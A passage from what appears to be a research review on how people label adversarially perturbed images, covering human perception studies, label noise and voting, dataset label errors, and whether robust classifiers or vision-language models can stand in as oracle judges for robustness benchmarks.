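Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small, and they are small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. They are not small by the standards of the leaderboard. A picture of this size has 150,528 colour values. If an attack changes every one of them by the usual 4/255, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation is

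4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1.

A perturbation of size 30 is about five times as large as the ImageNet bound of 4/255 allows, equivalent to moving every pixel value by almost 20 steps out of 255. Gaziv and colleagues also looked for the smallest perturbation that made people choose the target class more than 10% of the time. For their most effective network, it was about 9, which is also above the bound. The experiment therefore suggests that the original label is fairly safe at 4/255, although the tests with people did not use ℓ∞ attacks.

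It does show that the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to its effect on people. Earlier studies had mostly used ordinary networks to make the perturbations and found that people barely reacted. Benchmarks for robust models use perturbations made by attacking robust models, and these do change what people see. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors on leaderboards may therefore be on pictures that people would misread too.

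People are still more robust than the networks. It typically took a perturbation about twice as large to change people's answers as often as those of a separately trained robust network. An attack just strong enough to fool a robust model may therefore leave an image that people can still recognize, which fits the finding that most of the failures on CIFAR-10 were valid.

### Small effects and large changes

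Perturbations within the usual bounds can affect people without changing the label. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The perturbations ranged from 2/255 to 16/255, and people could look for as long as they liked. They chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by only about 3 to 7 percentage points, but consistently across three experiments with nearly 400 participants each.

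In most of these trials the photograph showed neither a cat nor anything like one, and nobody had to change their mind about what it showed. Veerabadran and colleagues ran a more direct test with a perturbation of 32/255, four times the CIFAR-10 bound. With unlimited time, people confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of trials. They did so in 8.9% of trials when the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down, which destroys most of its effect on networks. The attack therefore raised people's error rate by less than five percentage points, at a size where robust networks can produce pictures of another class.

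Much larger changes can leave the label people give an image unchanged if they aren't designed to make it resemble another class. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, covered photographs from ten ImageNet classes with coloured geometric patterns. Six people labelled 25 pictures at each of four strengths, without a time limit. They averaged more than 93% correct even at the highest strength, where the pattern was about half opaque. The accuracy of several networks in the comparison fell sharply from the lowest strength on.

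This result does not contradict the one from CIFAR-10, because the attack is of a different kind. The pattern has no bound on its size, and it is the same whatever the photograph shows. It hides parts of the object but does not add features of a different object, such as ears or wheels. Zimmerli and colleagues wanted changes that keep the meaning of a picture, and used the six people partly to confirm that theirs do. They cite the 90% plateau on CIFAR-10 from Bartoldson and colleagues and did not measure it themselves.

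No larger replication of the CIFAR-10 study seems to have appeared by December 2026. The newest study with human participants, by Reznik and colleagues, had far more raters, but its generated pictures have no original label that an attack could have changed. Redgrave and Czajka showed people photographs perturbed by 1/255 to 8/255, but asked them only whether they noticed an alteration.

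## How noisy are human labels of perturbed images?

Suppose ten people label an adversarially perturbed photograph of a cat, and six say "cat" while four say "dog". Some of the four may have clicked without looking. The perturbation may have made the animal hard to identify, so that careful people disagree. The question may have offered only those two answers, when several people would have preferred to say they couldn't tell. Or the original photograph may have shown both a cat and a dog, but was labeled only "cat" in the dataset. These problems have different remedies and can shift a robustness score in different directions.

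### Careless answers and ambiguous pictures

Attention checks catch some careless participants. Veerabadran and colleagues put eight trials with an obvious answer into each session of 104, and in most of their online experiments one wrong answer on these trials ended the session. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in the preprint of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, excluded people who didn't finish or whose median response time was under a second. This removed 205 of 1,800 participants, or 11%.

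If a share c of all answers are random clicks among k options, a class that careful judges choose with probability a receives a share of

(1 − c) × a + c/k.

If 10% of clicks are random and the rest come from careful judges who are right 95% of the time, accuracy falls to 90.5% with two options and 86.5% with ten. These losses are modest and affect all pictures about equally.

Some images are ambiguous, and an attack can make a clear image ambiguous. Attacks did this to some of Tramèr and colleagues' digits and to some of the CIFAR-10 photographs that Bartoldson and colleagues tested.

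### What voting does

Voting works well when judges make mistakes independently of each other. If each of n judges is right with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. Adding this up for k = 7 to 10 gives the chance that at least seven of ten judges agree on the right label. The table assumes that there are only two possible answers.

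| Each judge is right | At least 7 of 10 choose the right label | At least 7 of 10 choose the wrong label | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 80% | 88% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 60% | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| 50% | 17% | 17% | 66% |

Ten judges are therefore enough for a picture that most people can recognize. But if each judge is right only 60% of the time, more than half of the pictures get no label, and about one in eight of the consensus labels is wrong.

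Adding judges helps only if the voting rule suits the difficulty of the picture. With a simple majority and judges who are right 60% of the time, 11 judges choose the right label in about 75% of cases and 101 judges in about 98%. But under a rule that requires 70% agreement, a larger panel is less likely to produce a label, because the share of correct votes settles near 60%. A panel of 100 judges reaches the threshold only about 2% of the time. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove ambiguous pictures, but labeling every picture would require a lower threshold.

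### When judges make the same mistake

All judges look at the same pixels, so whatever misleads one of them may mislead the others. Suppose judges are again right 80% of the time on average, but some pictures are harder than others. Each judge is right 95% of the time on three quarters of the pictures and 35% of the time on the remaining quarter, which contain an illusion. Ten judges now reach a wrong consensus on about 13% of all pictures, compared with 0.1% if every picture were equally hard. A very large panel deciding by simple majority would be right on 75% of the pictures, which is worse than the 80% average for a single judge.

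Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between judges' errors. The vote share of n judges then varies from picture to picture as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In this example ρ is about 0.42, so ten judges are worth about two independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 2.4.

One unperturbed photograph in ImageNet is labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical to anyone but an expert. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They note that majority voting reduces random errors but not systematic bias, and cite a finding that one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd labels for such closely related classes.

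Adversarial images seem to produce shared answers too. Veerabadran and colleagues found images that swayed several separate groups of participants in the same way. In one experiment in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, by Dujmović and colleagues, people viewed artificial patterns that ten networks confidently assigned to the same class, and they agreed with each other more often than with the networks. A strong consensus is therefore good evidence of what people see, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right about what was photographed.

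### How the choice of answers creates agreement

The best-known dispute about human labels for adversarial images was about how researchers asked the question. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could guess what label a network had given an image. Many of the images were abstract patterns that a program had evolved until the network AlexNet classified them as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants saw a pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and one taken at random from another pattern, and picked the one they thought the machine had given. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time.

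In one later experiment, the second label was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob it had labeled a bagel. In others, people chose from all 48 labels, and one group simply answered the question "What is this?". Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. In their reply, Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement from the same data.

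| Images | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with a random second label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, guessing the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
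| Perturbed handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one match. By this method, random guessing would produce about 45% agreement. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the patterns.

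Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether the wrong options had made the task easy. They showed people ten of the patterns with four labels for each. One group, given AlexNet's label and three random ones, chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time. For the other group, the three alternatives were chosen to share some visible feature of the pattern. For an orange curve that AlexNet called a volcano, they were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. AlexNet had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet classes available. People were apparently using colour and shape to rule out bad options, which helped little when every option fitted. However, the researchers picked the competing labels by eye, so 28.5% is not a neutral estimate of agreement either.

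The digit experiment is closest to the usual setting of robustness research because it started from recognisable pictures. But participants knew that the machine had misclassified each digit, and they could not choose the original one. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that reanalysed the published data, found that most answers were "8", regardless of the machine's label. It also counts a participant as above chance only if a confidence interval excludes guessing, which reduces the share above chance from 91% to 31% in the experiment with the network's second choice. This test is strict, since a participant must agree with the network on at least 32 of 48 patterns to pass, so someone with a real but weak tendency to agree would often fail.

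Average agreement was still above chance in all eight experiments, so people do pick up something that the networks use. But this is weak evidence about oracle labels, which should record what people think a picture shows. Someone who chooses "bagel" for a golden blob because the only alternative is "pinwheel" may not think it shows a bagel. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily name the machine's class without seeing the options, and compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be a dog. If people had been offered a "cannot be labelled" option, they would probably have chosen it for many of these patterns.

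### Viewing time

A short glimpse also makes people easier to influence. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had 38 people sort photographs into one of two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, then random black-and-white patterns flashed to stop people from examining the afterimage. The perturbations were up to 32/255, large enough to notice. The researchers made them with ten networks and a filter that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision.

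A noisy perturbation could cause mistakes simply by spoiling the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues used upside-down perturbations as a control. Veerabadran and colleagues later republished this experiment and reported that the average error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one. The effect size was a moderate 0.66 standard deviations.

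In another part of the experiment, both available answers were wrong. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The perturbation here was slightly larger, at 40/255. People chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. A loss of picture quality could not explain this preference, because neither answer was correct.

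In one of the untimed comparisons by Veerabadran and colleagues, the two versions of each photograph were perturbed towards different classes. For example, one version of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some questions asked which version looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question in the direction the networks predicted, so they were not just picking the clearer or more distorted picture.

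At 2/255, the smallest perturbation, 52% of people's choices went to the version that the attack favoured, where guessing would give 50%. For a network that was not used to make the perturbations, the figure was 85.3%. Inattention cannot explain much of this gap, because even if a tenth of the answers were random clicks, the figure for attentive people would be only 52.2%. When people classified single pictures, they made few errors even at 16/255.

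Unhurried viewing seems the right condition for defining the oracle in a robustness benchmark. Elsayed and colleagues rely on it to argue that they fooled people without changing the true class, since the perturbed pictures generally keep their class for someone with no time limit. A person who takes a spider for a snake and then looks again has corrected a mistake, and a benchmark that used the first impression as the truth would mark a model correct for making the same mistake. Brief viewing is useful for detecting small influences and for comparing a model with a person who has to react quickly.

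Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every visible object in ImageNet photographs. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only after zooming in, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator had searched. The researchers then changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing. A similar standard would make sense for perturbed images, with a fixed display size, no zooming and no time limit.

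This choice also decides whether a shared illusion counts as noise. If nearly everyone who looks carefully at an attacked picture of a frog sees a deer, the oracle label is by definition "deer". Elsayed and colleagues point out that anyone who claims unhurried people were fooled needs a better source of truth than human labels. For the sidewinder, that source was the record of where the photograph came from. For an attacked picture, such a record establishes only what the picture showed before the attack.

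### Wrong and incomplete dataset labels

The original label can be wrong even before an image is perturbed. Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

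*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared these annotations with an earlier relabelling. Excluding unsure cases, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to the new annotations and 15.7% according to the older ones. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of photographs, so neither is a perfect reference. CIFAR-10's labels are much cleaner, differing from the most common human answer in CIFAR-10H for just 0.8% of test pictures.

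These errors are concentrated among the pictures that models get wrong. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 conventionally trained classifiers in the study had misclassified, and found that 61% of those with a clear annotation had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object for which no classifier had named a class that was present. This matters for any study that saves money by showing people only a model's failures. The effect must be small in the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, because about 80 wrong labels could make up at most 3% of the 2,629 failures. On ImageNet, where the best robust model on the leaderboard fails on about 38% of attacked photographs, up to 29% of the failures could have a wrong label.

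Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked photographs that a ResNet-101 had classified correctly, drawn from 20 ImageNet classes. They showed each attacked photograph to five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and asked whether the class the network now predicted was relevant to the image. At least four workers said yes for 22.01% of the photographs. Counting those predictions as correct reduced the network's error rate under attack from 92.04% to 76.78%.

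Some of the 22% of photographs may have fit the network's new label before the attack, so the figure doesn't show that the attack changed what they depicted. For example, the network called a jeep an ambulance after the attack, but the jeep has a red cross on it, so "ambulance" was already a plausible answer. Stock and Cisse did not ask workers about the same class on the unperturbed photograph, so nobody knows how many of the 22% they would have accepted anyway. They did ask about the network's ordinary mistakes, and counting the accepted answers as correct cut its error rate on unperturbed photographs from 22.69% to 9.47%. Workers thus accepted 58% of ordinary mistakes and a far smaller share of those caused by the attack.

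The wording also made labels easy to accept, because a worker could consider both "jeep" and "ambulance" relevant to the same picture. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which one they would have chosen. Acceptance also depended on how the picture was presented. When workers saw only the parts that had most influenced the network, they accepted 30.80% of its answers.

However, the corrected error rate of 76.78% may still be too high. The figures are consistent only if the correction leaves out photographs that the network had misclassified before the attack. If workers had also accepted 58% of the network's answers for those photographs, the error rate would be about 64%.

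### Effects on measured robust accuracy

Labelling errors can lower or raise a model's measured accuracy, depending on how researchers use the labels. If a model gives the oracle label for 700 of 1,000 attacked pictures in ten classes, its true accuracy is 70%. If people relabel all 1,000 pictures and 5% of their labels are random, measured accuracy falls to about 67%. If people instead check only the 300 failures and wrongly reject 10% of them as invalid, 30 pictures are excluded and measured accuracy rises to 700 out of 970, or 72.2%.

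The table compares the standard benchmark, which uses only original labels, with a study in which people recheck the model's failures and excuse or remove some of them.

| Source of error | Standard benchmark | Recheck of failures only |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | No effect | Up, when they remove valid pictures |
| Ambiguous pictures | Down, when the model gives a reasonable second answer | Up, when the rule removes pictures that people can still read |
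| Wrong or incomplete dataset labels | Down when the model is right, up when it repeats a wrong label | Up, because false credit remains |
| Options or wording that favour the model's answer | No effect | Up |
| Very short viewing time | No effect | Up, when people briefly make the model's mistake |

Leading options can also bias labels toward the original class. If the list leaves out the class that people now see, they may choose the original one, and the model's correct answer stays marked as an error.

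False credit, which a model gets for matching a wrong label, is easy to overlook because researchers tend to recheck only failures. Guo measured it on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs with no adversarial attack. When Guo accepted either the original label or any class the new annotators had found, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only classes that were actually present, and kept only the photographs that contained at least one. On those photographs, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model lost 13% of its earlier successes, in which it had named objects that were not there. A study of attacked images could make the same check by having people label a random sample of the model's successes along with its failures.

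## Can another model stand in for the human?

A program that labelled pictures as people do would make oracle labels much cheaper. At its June 2025 price, GPT-4o could label each of the 5.5 million perturbed pictures in a small CIFAR-10 training run once for about $9,000, whereas ten human judgements per picture would cost $1.3 million. A classifier run on the laboratory's own machines would be cheaper still, and fast enough to supply labels during training.

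Replacing the human with another model is circular, because the stand-in is itself an image classifier. If attacks never fooled it, researchers could use it in place of the model they are testing. Otherwise, some of its labels will be wrong, and the effect on a robustness score depends on which labels are wrong.

Suppose there are two classes, a model misclassifies 300 of 1,000 attacked pictures, and a stand-in mislabels 100 of the 1,000. If the stand-in is equally likely to mislabel the pictures the model gets right and those it gets wrong, it hides 30 failures and turns 70 right answers into apparent errors, so the measured error rate is 34%. If all 100 mistakes fall on pictures the model gets wrong, the measured rate is 20%. The stand-in agrees with people on 90% of the pictures in both cases, so it needs both a good agreement rate and different weaknesses from the model under test.

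### Robust classifiers

An adversarially trained classifier seems a natural stand-in for the human because it is hard to fool. In support, Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small images, in which people shown images designed to make a robust and an ordinary network disagree tended to side with the robust one. Their own study tested what happens when both networks are robust.

The experiment used four ImageNet classifiers of different designs, all adversarially trained at 4/255. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of classes, such as "lion" and "race car", a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator to find an image that one classifier would confidently place in the first class and the other in the second. The researchers chose 1,008 images from about 2,700 searches. Sixty people then decided which of the two classes each image showed, with ten judgements per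 image.

On the images that targeted it, each classifier predicted individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority vote of the other nine people who saw the same image predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them on only 45.3% to 54.5% of images, so ambiguous images don't explain the difference.

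Part of this result follows from the design. The two targeted classifiers always choose opposite classes, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four classifiers has to be about 50%. But one classifier could still have done much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial human answers from one classifier's predictions, with a realistic amount of disagreement. That classifier then scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With the real answers, none of the four did much better than the rest. When the researchers also took confidence into account, two of the classifiers were weakly related to human judgement.

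The four classifiers agreed with people more often, on 64.6% to 72.0% of judgements, when the images targeted a different model, as they normally would for a stand-in. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, none of which had been used to make the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, and the best reached 73.2%, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy, with or without an attack, reliably predicted how well it matched people, so leaderboard rank is a poor guide to choosing a stand-in.

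Using a model that the attack did not target therefore helps considerably, but still falls 14 points short of human agreement. These percentages don't carry over directly to perturbed photographs. Reznik and colleagues selected images on which robust classifiers disagree, whereas an ordinary attacked test set includes many images that all of them recognise. Their images also lie outside the small regions around photographs where adversarial training constrains a model, and they stress that the result is not a failure of norm-bounded robustness.

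A robust classifier would probably match people more often on photographs perturbed by 4/255, where the original object usually remains visible. Pictures whose human label has changed are harder. The most robust digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested missed every such change at a bound of 0.3, and a stand-in with that weakness would return the original label.

### A separately trained network

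Ali Borji's *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* uses a second network to estimate when people can no longer recognise a picture. The attack starts with a CIFAR-10 photograph that a ResNet-18 classifies correctly. It changes the picture by at least a set ℓ2 distance while keeping the ResNet-18's loss on the correct label low. The ResNet-18 still gives the correct label with almost complete confidence when the picture looks like coloured noise. The largest perturbations have an ℓ2 size of 16, about nine times the maximum allowed by a bound of 8/255.

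The stand-in was VGG-11, a network with a different design that Borji trained separately. As a control, Borji added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the same photographs. The table shows how often VGG-11 and the five people in the pilot gave the correct class.

| ℓ2 size | People, attack | VGG-11, attack | People, random noise | VGG-11, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 93% | 85% | 93% |
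| 2.5 | 88% | 96.5% | 81% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 64% | 44% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% | 48.5% | 5% | 14.5% |

VGG-11's fall to 48.5% correctly indicates that the attacked pictures become hard to recognise while the ResNet-18 stays at 100%. But that figure overestimates human accuracy by about 40 points. On random noise, VGG-11 mostly errs the other way, failing on many pictures that people can still read, so a single correction factor could not fix both errors.

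One likely reason is that the attack preserves or adds patterns that networks use and people do not. VGG-11's slightly better accuracy at perturbation size 2.5 than on unperturbed pictures fits this explanation. The result also depends on the network attacked. When Borji made the pictures with a vision transformer, a different type of network, the recognisers' accuracy fell to 12–14% at the largest size.

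Borji also tried other stand-ins. A network trained only on outlines classified 60% of the unperturbed pictures correctly, which was too few for it to be useful. CLIP, which learned from captioned images and can classify a picture by comparing it with class names, scored 66% on attacked pictures and 17% on noise at size 8. These scores are almost the same as VGG-11's but far from people's 37% and 44%, so two stand-ins can agree closely with each other and still be poor predictors of how people label pictures.

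The pilot is small, with 260 judgements, only 12 of them on attacked pictures of size 16. The 8% in the table is one correct answer out of those 12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 25%. People could also choose "cannot tell", which they did 83% of the time at this size, while VGG-11 always had to name a class. If they had guessed at random instead of choosing "cannot tell", their accuracy would have been about 16%, still far below VGG-11's. The pilot therefore supports the claim that people fail where the attacked model succeeds.

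The human results cannot confirm Borji's further claim that attacked pictures are easier to recognise than pictures with equally large random noise. The difference is large for VGG-11, but for people it is small, changes direction between sizes 5 and 8, and lies within the margin of error. The stand-in models don't support a general rule either, because on ImageNet CLIP recognised attacked pictures less well than noisy ones, by 33% to 61% at the largest size.

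### Pictures that show no class

Another problem is that people often answer "cannot tell", but an ordinary classifier cannot return ⊥. One could add a detector for unusual pictures, but Borji found that two detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of the attacked pictures. A third, which measured how far a picture's features lay from those of normal pictures, flagged every attacked picture. When Borji changed the attack to reduce this distance as well, the third detector flagged none, and the attack still worked at least 99% of the time.

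Software-testing researchers have studied the same question as "input validity". They call a picture valid if people can assign it any label from the list, even if it isn't the original one. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) found that older automatic validators, which measured how closely a picture resembled the training data, matched human judgements 78% of the time. The validators rejected nearly two thirds of the pictures from one generator even though people could still read them.

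In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) compared four validators on pictures that five programs had made to fool image classifiers. Two crowdworkers judged each picture, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. The table shows how often each validator matched the crowdworkers. DeepNaqqal is a network that the researchers trained on at most 350 human-labelled pictures per dataset, plus slightly altered copies. The other three validators are vision-language models, which accept a picture and text and answer in words.

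| Validator | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |

A few hundred human labels thus helped more than using a much larger general model. Agreement with people also varied with the source of the pictures. In a further test on ImageNet, GPT-5.1 matched people on 98.0% of pictures from a program that changes lighting or covers parts of the image, and on 68.3% of pictures from one that searches the inputs of an image generator. For GPT-4o, the figures were 100% and 48.6%. An agreement rate measured on one kind of attack may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

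DeepNaqqal's ImageNet version is also not fully independent of the model under test, because it reuses the features of VGG16, the network that the test pictures were designed to fool. It still scored high, but the pictures were not designed to fool DeepNaqqal itself.

### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models can follow the instructions a human judge would get, including permission to decline. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) makes the most careful use of this ability. It tests vision-language models by altering a picture, a text or both, and uses another such model to decide whether a changed answer is a mistake. Suppose the original question is "What color are the donuts?" and the known answer is "brown". If the model under test answers "yellow" after an edit, it may have made an error, or the edit may have turned the donuts yellow.

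The judge makes two separate checks. In the first, it sees the original picture and text, the known answer and the altered version, but not the tested model's output. It then returns one of four verdicts:

- Preserved: the altered input is valid and has the same answer as before.
- Changed: the altered input has a different answer.
- Invalid: the altered input makes no sense for the task.
- Abstain: the judge cannot decide.

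In the second check, the judge also receives the tested model's output and labels it correct or incorrect. *VLTest* reports a failure only if the first verdict is "preserved" and the second is "incorrect". In image classification terms, "preserved" corresponds to an oracle-invariant image, "changed" to an oracle-sensitive one and "invalid" to ⊥.

Of 148,314 outputs that differed from the original answers, the judge confirmed 81.7% as failures. In another 14.8%, it found that the correct answer had changed, so a test that relied on the original answer would have counted those as failures too.

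Nine graduate students then labelled samples of the results without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures reported by the main version of *VLTest*, depending on the task and type of failure. Some of these figures are based on fewer than 40 cases, so they could easily be off by ten points. The students also agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections they checked. On 90 original pictures that an image generator had only reconstructed, the judge's first check matched the students' labels in 95.6% of cases.

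These figures apply to pictures edited with an image generator, not to attacks within a norm bound. Duan and colleagues warn that showing the judge the known answer may bias it towards "preserved", and the errors the students found included missed changes. *VLTest* examines only outputs that differ from the known answer, so it misses invariance-based errors. For example, if an edit turns the donuts yellow and the model still says "brown", the method never sends that case to the judge.

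Other recent results on generated or altered pictures are encouraging when the question is simple. *EquiSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two annotators on 600 generated pictures of people, and all three could answer "uncertain". GPT-4o agreed with each annotator at least 97.8% of the time about gender and eyeglasses. On perceived race, with five categories, it agreed with them 82.7% to 95.3% of the time, while they agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. CLIP agreed with them only 50% to 55% of the time. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a Qwen model judged pictures that researchers had altered by intervening inside an image generator. In four of five experiments, it agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

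Models label difficult photographs less reliably, even without an attack. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) had annotators review difficult ImageNet photographs with GPT-4o's answer among several anonymous suggestions. The annotators accepted its answer, alone or together with the existing label, for only about half of the photographs. GPT-4o's measured accuracy still rose from 34% to 55% because they corrected many of the existing labels. GPT-4o was useful for finding labels to recheck, but not reliable enough to replace the annotators.

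The most direct evidence for photographs attacked within a norm bound is still the CIFAR-10 study, in which GPT-4 recognised the original class about 20 percentage points less often than people did. Models are much stronger now, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a newer one.

### How an attack can fool the judge

Attackers can also target the judge. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik and Naseer, 2026) reports that adversarial perturbations reduced the performance of vision-language models to near zero unless the models had a robust vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Randomly transforming each picture before the model received it restored performance to about the level of robust models. This could protect a judge against attackers who don't know about the defence, but those who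 do can often average over the randomness, as Zhang and colleagues did with the ensemble defence.

An attack on a classifier isn't normally aimed at the judge, which gives the judge some protection. The judge loses that protection if the attacker's success depends on its verdict. In a public contest with an automatic judge, for example, an attacker could win with a picture that fools the judge even though the classifier labels it correctly. Training could have a similar problem, since a network rewarded for matching the judge may learn the judge's mistakes.

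Overall agreement rates can also hide a judge's errors. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) had 13 vision-language models label sentences, then attached irrelevant pictures to the same sentences. A misleading picture changed 14.7% of the labels, but agreement with the human majority only went from 54.4% to 54.7%, because nearly as many labels became wrong as became right. An attack could likewise change many of a stand-in's labels without changing its agreement rate.

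### When a stand-in is defensible

Researchers need to measure how often a stand-in model agrees with people and compare that with how often people agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a statistical test for this that needs only a modest set of human labels. But the test requires the same people to label every item, which is impractical when each participant sees only part of a large collection. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement.

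The test draws three human labels for each picture and measures their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's, measures again, and repeats this on many random resamples of the pictures. By default, the model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, agreement falls by less than a tenth of the disagreement among people.

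On CIFAR-10H, human agreement was 0.88, so the permitted loss in agreement was 0.1 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.012. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.7 Flash raised agreement to 0.90, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.74. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method on these images, and only eight passed, all of them at least as accurate as the average person. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that a well-known model can replace a person, even if the model was released in 2026.

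About 100 pictures are often enough for the test. Collecting three human labels for each would cost about $7 at the wages Reznik and colleagues paid. The pictures must come from the attack being studied, not from an unperturbed collection such as CIFAR-10H. The test also means little when people hardly agree with each other, because even random answers can pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which may exclude collections of mostly ambiguous pictures.

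Independence is harder to measure, but researchers can take some simple precautions. The stand-in should have a different design and training history from the model under test, and the attack should have no access to it. Choosing a model from a different company is not enough, because two vision-language models may contain the same vision encoder. Duan and colleagues chose a judge from a different family than any of the models they tested, and checked that their automatic filters used a different encoder. Researchers can also compare the stand-in's error rate on cases where the tested model failed with its error rate on cases where the tested model succeeded, which would reveal the difference between 34% and 20% in the example above.

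The remaining safeguard is to have people label a random sample of the pictures, including those the tested model got right, without seeing the stand-in's answers. Suppose a model's accuracy on 10,000 attacked pictures is 76% by the stand-in's labels, and people check 500 of them. By their labels, 20 answers that were counted as right are wrong, and 10 that were counted as wrong are right. The stand-in's labels therefore overstated accuracy by a net 10 answers in 500, or two points, and the corrected estimate is 74%.

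The combined method has a 95% margin of error of about 2.1 points, compared with 3.8 points for the 500 human labels alone. People would have to label about 1,600 pictures to match it, so the stand-in saves about two thirds of the human work here despite its mistakes. Ten judgements on each of the 500 pictures would cost about $120. The result is still too imprecise to rank two methods half a point apart, and each newly attacked model needs its own audit.

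If the stand-in supplies labels during training, researchers need to repeat the audit as the attacked pictures change. Testing 100 new pictures at each of five points in training, with three human labels per picture, would cost about $36.
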